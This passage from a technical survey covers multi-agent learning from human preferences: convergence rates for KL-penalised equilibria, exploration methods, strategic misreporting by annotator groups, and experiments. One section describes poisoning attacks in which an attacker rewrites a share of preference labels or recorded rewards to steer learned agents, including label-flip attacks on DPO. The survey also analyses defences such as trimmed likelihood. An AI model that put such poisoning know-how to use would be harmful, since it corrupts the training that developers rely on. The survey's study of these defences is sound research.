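where C is the coverage constant around the reference policy, |Q| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes only twice as many samples.

The faster rate comes from a cancellation. The learned policy is an exact equilibrium of the fitted game, so no agent can gain by deviating there. An agent's possible gain in the true game is therefore the sum of two errors:

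(true best response − estimated best response) + (estimated value of the policy − true value of the policy)

The second error is the average mistake in the fitted reward under the learned policy. With a KL penalty, the best-response value changes smoothly with the rewards, and its slope with respect to any action's reward is the probability that the best response gives to that action. In the fitted game, the agent's best response is its own learned policy, so the first error contains the same average with the opposite sign. The averages cancel, leaving a term proportional to the squared mistake, which falls as 1/n under least squares.

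For example, suppose a single agent has two equally good actions, the reference picks each half the time, β is 1, and the agent overestimates one reward by 0.1. It then picks that action 52.5% of the time, which lowers its payoff in the penalised game by 0.00125. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the loss to about 0.0003, a quarter as much. Without a penalty, the agent would always pick the action that looks better, and if that action were slightly worse, an error of 0.1 could lower its payoff by up to 0.1.

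GANE still has to compute a Nash equilibrium, so Chen and Zhang also give an efficient algorithm, General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD), which finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents play the fitted game against one another for T rounds. After each round, every agent updates its policy to

πᵢ(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( average fitted reward of a so far / β )

where the average is over the other agents' policies in the rounds so far. In deployment, a shared random signal picks one of the rounds, and all the agents use their policies from it. The error is at most of the order of

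m log T / (βT) + m √( C · e^(m/β) · log(|Q|/δ) / n )

plus a smaller term that falls as 1/n. With 10,000 samples, about 100 rounds are enough to keep the first term from dominating as the data grow.

GAMD has the slower rate because the errors no longer cancel. In the earlier example of an urgent slot, the two agents use a shared coin to decide which of them claims it, so they never claim it together while both follow the coin. If one agent ignores the coin, both sometimes claim the slot. The errors in the two situations therefore concern different joint actions and need not cancel.

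### What the faster rate applies to

Both algorithms learn from noisy observations of the rewards rather than from comparisons. A version for comparisons looks feasible in one-step games, because the squared error of a Bradley–Terry fit also falls as 1/n when the comparisons link the relevant joint actions, and adding a constant to an agent's rewards does not affect the cancellation. Chen and Zhang do not prove a result for it, however, and they leave games with several steps to future work.

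A larger limitation is that the penalised equilibrium differs from an ordinary one. Suppose each agent has ten actions and a reference policy that picks evenly among them. The penalty for any policy is between 0 and β ln 10, or about 2.3β, so an agent at a penalised equilibrium can raise its true reward by at most 2.3β. For this bound to limit the gain to 0.1, β must be about 0.043 (η = 23 in Chen and Zhang's notation, where η = 1/β). For two agents, e^(m/β) is then about 10²⁰, which is so large that the guarantee is useless.

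In this example, though, the true difficulty is much smaller. The exponential factor bounds how many times more likely an action can be under the learned policy than under the reference. GANE's proof needs this bound only for the agents that are not deviating, so with two agents the factor is e^(1/β), or 10¹⁰. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so if the reference chooses evenly among ten actions, the learned policy can make none of them more than ten times as likely. Using this bound in the proof replaces 10¹⁰ with 10. This does not help with free text, because a reference model gives any particular reply a tiny probability.

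Even with the smaller factor, GANE is no faster than pessimism at finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The error in the penalised game is proportional to 1/(βn), while the difference between the penalised and ordinary equilibria is proportional to β. The best choice of β makes both of order 1/√n. With the exponential factor, the guaranteed gap shrinks much more slowly, because β can shrink only about as fast as 1/log n. Going from one million samples to 100 million would then lower the guaranteed gap by only about a quarter.

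So the 1/n rate is useful mainly to developers who want the penalised equilibrium itself. Many do, because the penalty helps keep a language model's text fluent. But a hospital worried that one booking agent might learn to exploit the other would care about the ordinary gap.

### Zero-sum games

The exponential factor disappears when there are two players with exactly opposite interests. *Beyond Pessimism*, which Zhang, Chen and Jiang published in April 2026, uses the same two steps as GANE: fit the payoffs by least squares, then solve the penalised game. In a one-step game, its error is at most of the order of

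(1/β + 1/β³) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n

where |G| is the number of candidate payoff functions. With β at 0.043, the factor in the first bracket is about 12,000 instead of 10²⁰.

The improvement comes from the symmetry of a zero-sum game, where a mistake in the estimated payoff makes an outcome look better for one player by exactly as much as it makes it look worse for the other. When the proof compares the learned equilibrium with the true one, the mistakes cancel wherever both players have moved away from the true equilibrium. The remaining mistakes occur where only one player has moved, and unilateral coverage controls them. GANE's proof lacks this cancellation, so it needs accurate rewards near the learned policy and relies on the penalty to keep that policy close to the reference. The zero-sum result, however, needs coverage around the unknown equilibrium.

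Zhang, Chen and Jiang also explain why earlier work on the same penalised games obtained a rate of only 1/√n. That work used pessimistic methods, which deliberately underestimate the payoffs by about the size of the statistical error, which is of order 1/√n. The proofs bound the gap by the size of that underestimate, so the bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√n.

For an ordinary zero-sum equilibrium, however, pessimism has the better guarantee. If C does not change with β, choosing β to balance the factor of 1/β³ against a difference proportional to β gives a total gap of order n^(−1/4). Halving the gap would take 16 times as many samples, compared with four times for pessimism.

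These zero-sum results are most relevant to preference games, where the payoff is a preference probability. Each label is a noisy observation of that payoff, which meets the requirement for observed rewards. The method also works with cyclic preferences, but it pools feedback from the whole population without distinguishing between groups.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang also analyse self-play, which avoids solving the game exactly. After T rounds, the latest policy has an additional error of order 1/(β√T). The constants in their proof are large, so with β at 0.1, it takes about 5.8 million rounds to guarantee that this error is below 0.1. Other solvers may need far fewer. Once the payoffs have been fitted, finding the equilibrium takes computation but no more data. When the payoffs are known, EGPO, the look-ahead method described earlier, halves its error bound at regular intervals.

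In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) set out to extend the 1/n rate to games with several steps. Their method works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the value of the next state, then solves the penalised game at every state. The stated error grows as H⁵/β + H⁹/β³ and falls as 1/n, and a self-play version adds a term of order H⁴/(β√T).

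The theorem has a side condition that almost nothing satisfies. If α is the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, the condition simplifies to

1/β + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

Even with H = 1, α would have to be at least 0.78. A policy that randomises between two or more actions gives at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or less, so only a deterministic reference can satisfy the condition. The penalty then forces the learned policy to copy the reference exactly, so the theorem as stated does not establish the faster rate for any useful case.

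A repair seems possible, because the term log(1/α) comes from a loose bound on how large the penalised values can be. Either player can avoid its own penalty by following the reference, so the value of the penalised game lies between the lowest and highest payoffs, whatever α is. Using this fact would probably reduce the condition to β ≥ 4H², which is still a very strong penalty. With two steps, it would keep each action's probability within about 13% of the reference.

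### Collecting new comparisons

A few new labels can be more useful than any amount of offline data. In the booking game, comparisons of "both early" with "both late" can never show whether an earlier or a later request wins. If the hospital asks patients to compare "both early" with the outcome where only their own agent requests late, 62% will prefer "both early" in one game and 38% in the other. About 85 of these labels are enough to tell the games apart with 99% confidence.

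Developers who collect data during training also don't need to guess the equilibrium in advance. They can find a candidate, collect comparisons of the deviations from it and move to another candidate if one of the deviations turns out better. The results below cover a simpler case, in which a single policy learns a penalised preference game from the average person's choices. They measure regret, which is the sum of the policy's gaps over N rounds of new comparisons, so dividing it by N gives the average gap.

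The simplest approach is to keep comparing replies from the current model, but it can fail badly. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which INPO, the Nash method used as a baseline in the earlier multiplayer experiments, needs about e^(1/(4β)) samples to make progress. The model learns only from replies it generates, and it may almost never generate the ones that would expose its weaknesses. The exponential is about 12 when β is 0.1 but about 72 billion when β is 0.01. At the smaller value, the gap has a 95% chance of remaining large even after 900 million samples.

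Their alternative, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find replies in parts of the game that the model has learned poorly. ENPO pairs each of these with a reply from an earlier version of the model, then estimates how often people prefer each reply in the pair to the current model's replies. An extra term in the training loss keeps the main policy stable by favouring replies it has recently produced. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. A variant called BENPO has a regret of order log N, so its average gap falls almost as fast as 1/N, but it needs extra subroutines that the theory assumes are available. The analysis assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the equilibrium and nearly all the updates the algorithm might make.

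A model of preferences that generalises across replies can also reduce the need for exploration. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each reply by a list of d features and assume that

P(y preferred to y′) = μ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) )

where μ is an increasing function such as the logistic. The unknown matrix Θ changes sign when transposed, which ensures that the two replies' chances add up to 1. Unlike a reward model, this formula can represent cycles. With two features, place three replies at equal distances around a circle and let Θ have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each reply then beats the next with a probability of 70%.

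In this model, the gap of the estimated game's equilibrium policy is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ. The estimate always gives a policy exactly even odds against itself, so errors matter only to the extent that the best rival differs from the learned policy. The penalty keeps that difference small when the gap is small. Together, these facts bound the gap by the squared error rather than the error itself. The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, including KL, so the faster rates do not depend on a special property of KL.

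Lee and colleagues prove that a greedy method, which keeps sampling from the equilibrium of its current estimate, has a regret of at most the order of

d⁴ (log N)² / (β C_min) or d² √(N / C_min), whichever is smaller

C_min measures how well the available replies cover all d feature directions. The coverage assumption probably explains why the greedy method works without deliberate exploration even though INPO fails. If ordinary replies reveal every part of Θ, the model can predict how people would judge a reply it has never generated.

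The faster of the two rates may not matter in practice. With ten features and β and C_min both at 0.1, the second bound is smaller until N reaches about 8 trillion, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. Before that, the average gap falls as 1/√N. Lee and colleagues also analyse a method for problems with many features and a low-rank Θ. It explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows faster with N, as √N or N^(2/3), but the bound has no factor of d⁴.

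The table below compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms and most constants. For the online methods, the rate is for the average gap.

| Method | Feedback | Target | Coverage | Rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate minimisation (Zhang and colleagues) | Offline comparisons, one label per agent | Nash equilibrium, several agents and steps | Unilateral, around an equilibrium | 1/√n | No efficient algorithm |
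| GANE (Chen and Zhang) | Offline rewards | Penalised Nash equilibrium, several agents, one step | Unilateral, around the reference | e^(m/β) / (βn) | Needs a Nash solver |
| GAMD (Chen and Zhang) | Offline rewards | Penalised coarse correlated equilibrium, several agents, one step | Unilateral, around the reference | √(e^(m/β) / n) + 1/(βT) | Efficient for short lists of actions |
| *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang) | Offline payoffs or preference labels | Penalised zero-sum equilibrium, one step | Unilateral, around the equilibrium | (1/β + 1/β³) / n, plus 1/(β√T) with self-play | Efficient with self-play |
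| Multi-step version (Chen and colleagues) | Offline rewards | Penalised zero-sum equilibrium, several steps | Unilateral, around the equilibrium | 1/n + 1/√T, but only for a deterministic reference | Efficient with self-play |
| BENPO (Nan and colleagues) | New comparisons | Penalised preference game, one policy | Collected by exploring | 1/N | Needs additional subroutines |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | New comparisons | Penalised preference game with bilinear preferences, one policy | All feature directions | 1/N or 1/√N, whichever bound is smaller | Solves the estimated game each round |

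## Corrupted and strategic feedback

The guarantees described so far assume that people answer honestly, even if their answers are noisy. But some labels may be wrong because an annotator was careless or an attacker planted them, and a group may answer falsely to shift the result in its favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses the two problems together, but they need different defences. Careless or planted labels usually make up a small share of the data and often conflict with the rest. A strategic group controls all of its own labels and can keep them consistent, so none stands out.

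### When some of the comparisons are wrong

Nika and colleagues study the first problem for several agents with one source of feedback each. In their model, an attacker reads the whole dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of the records in any way, changing the trajectories as well as the labels. Their method follows the same plan as surrogate minimisation, but each stage limits the influence of altered records:

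1. Trimmed maximum likelihood fits each agent's reward to its labels, discards the share ε of comparisons that the fit makes least probable, and fits again. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.
2. Robust value estimation makes the same low and high value estimates as before, but with a form of regression that tolerates altered records.
3. Gap minimisation again picks the joint policy with the smallest total difference between them.

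Trimming works best on labels that contradict a strong preference. If 95% of patients prefer a polite reply to a rude one, planted labels for the rude reply are among the least probable, so trimming removes them first. When patients are evenly split on a pair, nobody can tell a planted label from a real one, so some error always remains.

Trimming can also remove honest people's labels. If 3% of patients need very simple language and the developers set ε to 5%, the fit may discard those patients' labels as corruption. Developers have to guess ε, and guessing high to be safe makes this more likely.

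Corruption can do more damage with several agents, because a change in one agent's behaviour changes what is best for the others. In the earlier template example with separate rewards, each agent gets 0.8 if both use the new template, 0.6 if it uses the old one, and 0 if it uses the new one alone. Suppose an attacker alters only the checking agent's labels, so that this agent seems to get less than 0.6 when both use the new template. The checking agent then always uses the old template, and the drafting agent does best to follow, even though its own labels are unaltered. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who changes recorded rewards can make a chosen policy each agent's best option whatever the others do. This can require much smaller changes to the rewards than attacking the agents separately.

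### How much a small amount of corruption costs

Nika and colleagues prove three bounds. The last column gives the scale of the corruption term when ε is 1%, before constants.

| Target | Coverage | Corruption term | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | Nearly proportional to ε | 0.01 |
| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | √ε | 0.1 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | √ε | 0.1 |

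Each term also grows with the number of agents, and collecting more data does not reduce it. To reduce √ε to 0.01, developers would have to limit corruption to at most one record in 10,000.

"Nearly proportional" leaves out two large factors. The first is exp(√log(m/(2δε))) for m agents and a permitted failure chance of δ. With two agents, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1%, this factor is about 16, which turns 0.01 into 0.16. The second is e^H for a game with H steps, or about 148 for five steps.

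Weaker coverage reduces robustness because an attacker can target whatever is rare in the data. Robust regression keeps the squared error, averaged over the data, to the order of ε. If only 1% of the records show what happens after a certain deviation, the attacker can make that estimate wrong by 1 while the average squared error is only 0.01. Uniform coverage prevents this by giving every direction of the feature space a fixed share of the data. With unilateral coverage, the proof relies only on the average squared error, whose square root is of order √ε.

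In the earlier example with five agents and ten actions each, developers must compare 45 deviations with the equilibrium. If they spread their comparisons evenly, each deviation gets about 2.2% of the data. An attacker who can alter 1% of all records (ε = 1%) can therefore flip 45% of the labels for one deviation. If 73% of people prefer the equilibrium to that deviation, the altered data put the figure at 28%, and the agent appears to gain by deviating. Keeping the altered share of labels below 5% for every deviation requires ε below about 0.11%.

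In this small example the damage is proportional to ε, with a large multiplier, so some games with unilateral coverage avoid the square root. Nika and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary in general. Their result has the same order in ε as earlier results for single agents and for two-player zero-sum games. For the zero-sum case, *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reports matching the optimal order under mild structural assumptions, even when only the clean data have minimal coverage.

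The uniform-coverage result assumes that comparisons reveal the reward weights in every feature direction, which is impossible in the linear games the paper studies. Transition probabilities add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every joint action and cancels out of every comparison. Measuring rewards relative to a reference action should fix this, for the same reason as before. Even then, the theorem requires coverage of at least 5ε in each remaining direction, which limits the model to about 80 features in a one-step game with ε at 1%.

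The unilateral-coverage results have a less obvious weakness. Some rewards that fit the data may still be far from the truth where comparisons are missing, so the algorithm searches for the plausible rewards that make the gap largest. It can't calculate which direction to search in, so it uses the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the trajectories. This substitute stays fixed throughout the search and is the same for every agent. If the two policies behave alike, it is zero, even when the true direction is not. Coverage alone does not make the substitute accurate, so I trust these two bounds less than the first.

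For the third result, the agents repeatedly play the estimated game at each step until their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which avoids a search over all joint policies. The running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size but much more slowly than an exponential. With m agents and d features, it includes a term (md)^log(1/ε). For two agents and 1000 features, this term is about 2 × 10¹⁵ at ε = 1% and 6 × 10²² at ε = 0.1%.

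The paper is theoretical and leaves implementing and testing the algorithms to future work. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents a related, more practical method for a single policy. It removes the K comparisons with the highest impact on training, or gives them less weight, before training with DPO. It tests this method against other versions of DPO on SHP, a dataset of human preferences.

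### How a group gains by answering falsely

Standard training on pooled labels effectively uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites work showing that this rule can give annotators a reason to misreport.

The earlier majority cycle shows how a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In that example, 40% of people ranked the replies A, B, C. A single reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair put B first, because B's win rates against the other two replies add up to 1.10, compared with 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C. If the 40% claim to prefer C in a quarter of their comparisons between B and C, B falls to 1.00 and C rises to 0.95, so A, their favourite, comes first. If they claim it every time, C, their least favourite, comes first.

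Keeping the groups' labels separate does not remove the incentive to misreport. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a single policy trained to maximise the average of k people's rewards, where each person labels their own comparisons. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show that neither the pessimistic welfare method of Zhong and colleagues nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof.

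Exaggeration is the simplest way to exploit an average. Suppose a hospital chooses how detailed its replies should be, from −1 (brief) to +1 (detailed), and each group's reward is that number times the group's weight.

| | Patients | Clinicians | Pharmacists | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weights | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Patients exaggerate | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0.33 | −1 |

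With honest reports, the average is negative, so the hospital sends brief replies and the patients get a reward of −1. If the patients report a weight of 4, the average becomes positive, the hospital sends detailed replies, and the patients get +1. The true average reward across the groups falls from 0.67 to −0.67. With a median instead of an average, the exaggeration has no effect, because the middle report would still be −1 even if the patients reported 100.

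The patients can exaggerate how much they care without lying about which reply they prefer, just by ignoring their doubts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a weight of 1 means choosing the detailed reply over the brief one 88% of the time, and a weight of 4 means choosing it 99.97% of the time. Capping the weight would help, but it would also understate how much some groups care.

Under a max-min objective, people can gain from a different lie. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a compromise gives two people 0.5 each, and an alternative gives the first person 0.75 and the second 0.375. The first person can get the alternative by pretending that the compromise is worth nothing to them.

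In the worst case, one strategic person can destroy nearly all the welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a choice between a reply that everyone else values highly and a reply that is worth almost nothing even to the person who misreports. The second reply has a feature that nobody cares about, and the person gets this reply chosen by claiming to care about that feature as much as the model allows. The construction gives the other people weak preferences, each at most 1/(k − 1) of the permitted maximum, so that one person can outweigh them all.

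### The price of strategyproofness

Any strategyproof method, meaning one in which nobody can ever gain by lying, can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people giving feedback. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must always follow the same voter. Suppose that voter values reply A at 1 and reply B at slightly less, while everybody else values A at nearly 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, for a total welfare of about 1, when B would have given about k. With ten people, that loses 90% of the achievable welfare, and better data would not help.

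Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by assuming that the policy can set each feature of its replies independently of the others, within fixed limits. Their method, the pessimistic median, estimates the weight each person gives each feature and builds a confidence set around each person's weights. It then takes the median weight across people for each feature. The confidence sets allow a range of possible medians, and the method chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over that range is highest.

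With independent features, only the sign of each median matters. Someone who wants more detail can't turn a negative median positive by asking for even more, and asking for less could only hurt them.

Without that independence, exaggeration can work again. Suppose the hospital has only two replies, one detailed and warm and the other neither, and compares them by adding the two medians. Three groups have weights on detail and warmth of (1, 0), (−0.3, −0.5) and (−1, 2). The medians are −0.3 and 0, so the second reply wins. If the first group reports (1, 1), the median for warmth rises to 1 and the group gets the detailed reply it wanted. The qualities of real replies are often linked in this way, because more detail usually takes longer to read.

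The method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from comparisons. If someone's true weight is 0.1 and the confidence set runs from −0.1 to 0.3, pessimism may treat that person as an opponent of the feature. Reporting a weight of 1 avoids this. Such exaggeration does not worsen the welfare guarantee, because it protects the correct sign. The most that person i can gain by misreporting is of the order of

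κᵢ √(d/n)

where n is the number of comparisons per person and κᵢ measures how well person i's comparisons cover every possible policy. A false report could lead to almost any policy, so the guarantee against lying needs uniform coverage, not just coverage of the best policy. If the developers need honesty to pay only when everyone else is honest too, covering the resulting policy is enough.

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare loss by terms of order √(d/k) and k√(d/n), the second multiplied by a coverage coefficient, and conclude that the method approaches the best policy as people and comparisons are added. This holds only if the average and the median of people's weights coincide. Suppose 60% of people give detail a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2. The average is 0.2, so detailed replies maximise average welfare, but with many people the median stays at −1. The lemma behind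 the first term does not account for such cases. A hospital would especially want to know how strongly each side feels when a majority with mild preferences disagrees with a strongly affected minority.

With only two groups, the usual median is the average of their reports, so it gives no protection against exaggeration. A standard remedy in social choice theory is to add a fixed third report, such as zero. If patients and clinicians then give a feature opposite signs, the median is zero and the hospital keeps its default. Neither group can gain by exaggerating, but a group with more at stake has no way to show it.

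### Charging for influence

Payments can preserve information about how strongly people feel. Park and colleagues use a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each person pays for the harm their report causes others. In the exaggeration example, the patients' false report lowers the other two groups' combined reward from 3 to −3, so the patients would pay 6 for a gain of 2. If they report honestly, they don't change the outcome and pay nothing.

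This makes honesty the best strategy and still maximises total welfare, but it requires measuring rewards and money on a common scale. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay annotators. A hospital could do this with paid labellers, but it could hardly do so with its patients. The mechanism also covers only one model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that payment schemes mostly deal with a single round of feedback, while workers who report repeatedly can lie to gain influence later. It studies that problem for several workers, but again with one model.

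### When the other agents respond

If each group has its own agent, there is no combined reward for a median to protect. A group may still benefit from misreporting its reward to its agent, even though the agent does its best for whatever reward it receives, because the other agents adapt.

In the earlier example of an urgent slot, two agents without a shared signal get 0.225 each at the equilibrium that treats them equally. Suppose the patients label their comparisons as if claiming the slot were always better. Their agent learns to claim it every time. The false report works as a commitment, so the clinicians' agent learns to leave the slot alone, which gives it 0.3 instead of 0, and the patients get 0.9. If the clinicians mislabel theirs in the same way, both agents always claim the slot and both groups get 0.

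Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse misreporting as a second game, in which users choose what to report to their agents. In one example, two firms tell their agents their production costs, and the agents decide how much to produce. If both firms report honestly, each earns 1/36. If only one firm understates its cost, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm earns 1/32. If both firms choose their best false reports, each earns only 1/50.

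Misreporting does not always leave users worse off. For games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users get the same payoffs as if everyone had been honest. In other games, both users can do better than with honest reports. In the booking game where both agents push, a group has nothing to gain from misreporting, because persuading its own agent to share would only make the group easier to exploit.

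*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that, with the other agents held fixed, the most a person can gain by misreporting to their own agent equals the agent's "within-range regret". This is the difference between what the agent achieves after an honest report and the best it could achieve after any report. In the urgent-slot example, if the clinicians' agent keeps claiming the slot 75% of the time, the patients' agent gets 0.225 whatever it does, so its regret is zero and honesty is optimal by this measure. The patients gain by misreporting only once the clinicians' agent retrains.

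Dube's result also implies that safety limits can give users a reason to lie. If an agent may bid at most 40% of the value its user reports, and the best bid is 50% of the true value, the user does best to overstate the value by a quarter. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that overstating the value benefited the user with all of them. A hospital that limited how aggressively its booking agents could act might therefore get exaggerated labels.

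No published result appears to cover strategic groups that train several agents through comparisons. Kolumbus and Nisan assume that users report numbers directly, and they leave Markov games with reinforcement learning to future work. The corruption bounds do not cover this case either, because a group that supplies all of one agent's labels can falsify all of them, which far exceeds a small ε. The closest available protection is the pessimistic median, which can apply to a team with one combined reward and a central developer who chooses the joint policy. Such a team counts as a single policy, but the median's assumptions must hold for the team's joint behaviour.

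## Experiments on training multi-agent systems from preferences

Researchers have tried only a few of these ideas on teams of agents. Zhang and colleagues tested the coverage theory most directly, by training small neural networks to play simple cooperative games. Researchers have since run experiments with teams of language models, but to answer different questions.

### A practical pipeline

Because surrogate minimisation has no efficient version, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler pipeline for their experiments:

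1. Fit a reward model for each agent to that agent's labels, with an extra penalty that keeps the predicted rewards smooth over time.
2. Train an imitation model, π_b, to predict the actions in the data, whether or not they were good ones.
3. Standardise the predicted rewards, add them up over the agents, and train the team to maximise this total plus β log π_b(s, a).

Smoothing is useful because a label depends only on a trajectory's total reward. Suppose a five-step trajectory is worth 10. A model that predicts rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 fits the labels as well as one that predicts 2 each time, but agents learn more easily from the second because it gives them feedback at every step. The smoothing penalty is the sum of the squared changes between neighbouring steps, which is 100 for the first model and 0 for the second.

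The imitation term is a rough form of pessimism. The theoretical version penalises actions whose value is uncertain, whereas the imitation term penalises actions that are rare in the data, because rarity is much easier to calculate. The penalty is zero for an action with a probability of 100% under π_b, 0.7β for one with a probability of 50%, and 4.6β for one with a probability of 1%, up to a cap of 10.

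### Four mixtures of data

Zhang and colleagues used four games. In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only the other knows. In Tag, three predators chase a prey whose policy is fixed. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. The first three are "particle" environments, where agents move around on a plane.

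For each game, the researchers mixed four kinds of play: expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, weaker teams, and random play. Each particle-game dataset had 38,400 trajectories and each Overcooked dataset had 960, with ten times as many comparisons as trajectories. The last three columns show the trained team's average return, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert | One weaker member | Weaker team | Random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
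|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −21.2 | −18.9 | 239 |
| With unilateral data | 50% | 25% | – | 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 222 |
| Expert and random | 75% | – | – | 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35 |
| Expert only | 100% | – | – | – | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3 |

In Tag, which requires precise movement, the proportion of expert play mattered more than variety.

Zhang and colleagues take these results to confirm that unilateral coverage is necessary. The relevant comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in whether a quarter of the data shows an expert team or a team with one weaker member. This change made a large difference in Overcooked and none in Spread or Reference. In Reference, adding random play to the expert data was enough. The Overcooked result does hold with a different learning algorithm, MABCQ, whose returns were 239, 215, 50 and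 1.

Even in Overcooked, the cause is unclear. A team with one weaker member provides examples of both unilateral deviation and mediocre play, and the mediocre play may help the reward model learn what separates good play from bad. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a dataset that replaced the mixed teams with uniformly mediocre ones.

The theory also doesn't predict that these teams need unilateral data. The pipeline trains all the agents on the same total reward, so, as explained earlier, a properly pessimistic method needs data on only the best joint policy. Copying the experts would presumably earn much more than 3 in Overcooked. I suspect the failure on expert-only data comes largely from the practical method. Expert trajectories are all similar, so the reward model has little to learn from, and standardising its predictions magnifies any small differences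 between them. The data also contains no examples of what happens after a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues measured the team's return but not its Nash gap, so none of the results directly tests for equilibrium. They could have estimated the gap by freezing all the agents but one, retraining that one on its true reward, and measuring how much its return increased.

The labels also had unusually little noise. A program generated them from the true returns, and a trajectory one standard deviation better than another would be preferred 99.3% of the time. No human groups were involved, so the labels did not reflect any disagreement between groups.

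### How much the penalties matter

The next table shows returns on the diversified data for different weights on the imitation term. The last row shows returns without smoothing at the default weight, which is 1 for Spread and Reference and 10 for the other two games.

| Setting | Spread | Reference | Tag | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | −22.6 | −19.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 | −22.0 | −19.4 | 4.3 | 0 |
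| β = 1 | −20.8 | −18.9 | 11.0 | 150 |
| β = 10 | −20.5 | −18.3 | 28.9 | 239 |
| β = 100 | −20.4 | −18.5 | 29.5 | 240 |
| No smoothing | −22.2 | −21.9 | 30.8 | 240 |

Without the imitation term, the agents earned nothing in Overcooked and very little in Tag. Increasing β almost always helped, so the agents may have gained more from staying close to recorded behaviour than from the learned rewards. But imitation can't fully explain the results, because expert-only data should be the easiest to imitate but gave the worst result in Overcooked. The paper does not include a comparison with agents that only imitate, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

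Smoothing improved the returns in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. This makes sense for Tag, where predators earn a reward only at the moment of a catch, so a smooth reward describes the task poorly. In Overcooked, the researchers had set the smoothing weight to a thousandth of its value in the other games.

In Spread, the pipeline also lost its advantage over random play when the team grew from four agents to seven. With four agents, a team trained on data that included unilateral deviations scored −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random play. With seven, it scored −25.5, compared with −23.6 for random play.

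### Skipping the reward model

In a two-stage pipeline, any error in the reward model carries over into the agents' training. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, avoid this by learning the value of actions directly from the comparisons. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking joint action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state. The reward is then the difference between them:

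r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where γ discounts future rewards. If Q is 8, the next state is worth 8 on average and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 8 − 7.2 = 0.8. With a KL penalty for moving away from the recorded behaviour, Q also determines V, so every choice of Q implies exactly one reward function. The method substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until it explains the labels.

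O-MAPL divides the work among agents by writing the team's Q as a weighted sum of one Q per agent. Each agent then imitates its recorded actions, each weighted by exp((Q − V)/β), where Q and V are the whole team's values. If β is 0.1, an action whose Q is 0.2 above V gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose Q is 0.2 below V gets 0.14. Bui and colleagues prove that the separately trained agents form the best joint policy for the weighted imitation objective, among policies in which the agents act independently.

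The experiments used simulated robots and battles in the video game StarCraft II. According to the paper, nobody has published a human-labelled preference dataset for this kind of multi-agent task, so the researchers made their own labels in two ways. They used a rule that marked whichever trajectory came from the better-quality dataset as preferred, and they also asked GPT-4o to choose. The table gives the average win rate over the 19 StarCraft tasks with rule-based labels and 2,000 comparisons per task.

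| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35% |
| The same without learned weights | 32% |
| Imitating the preferred trajectories | 26% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 24% |

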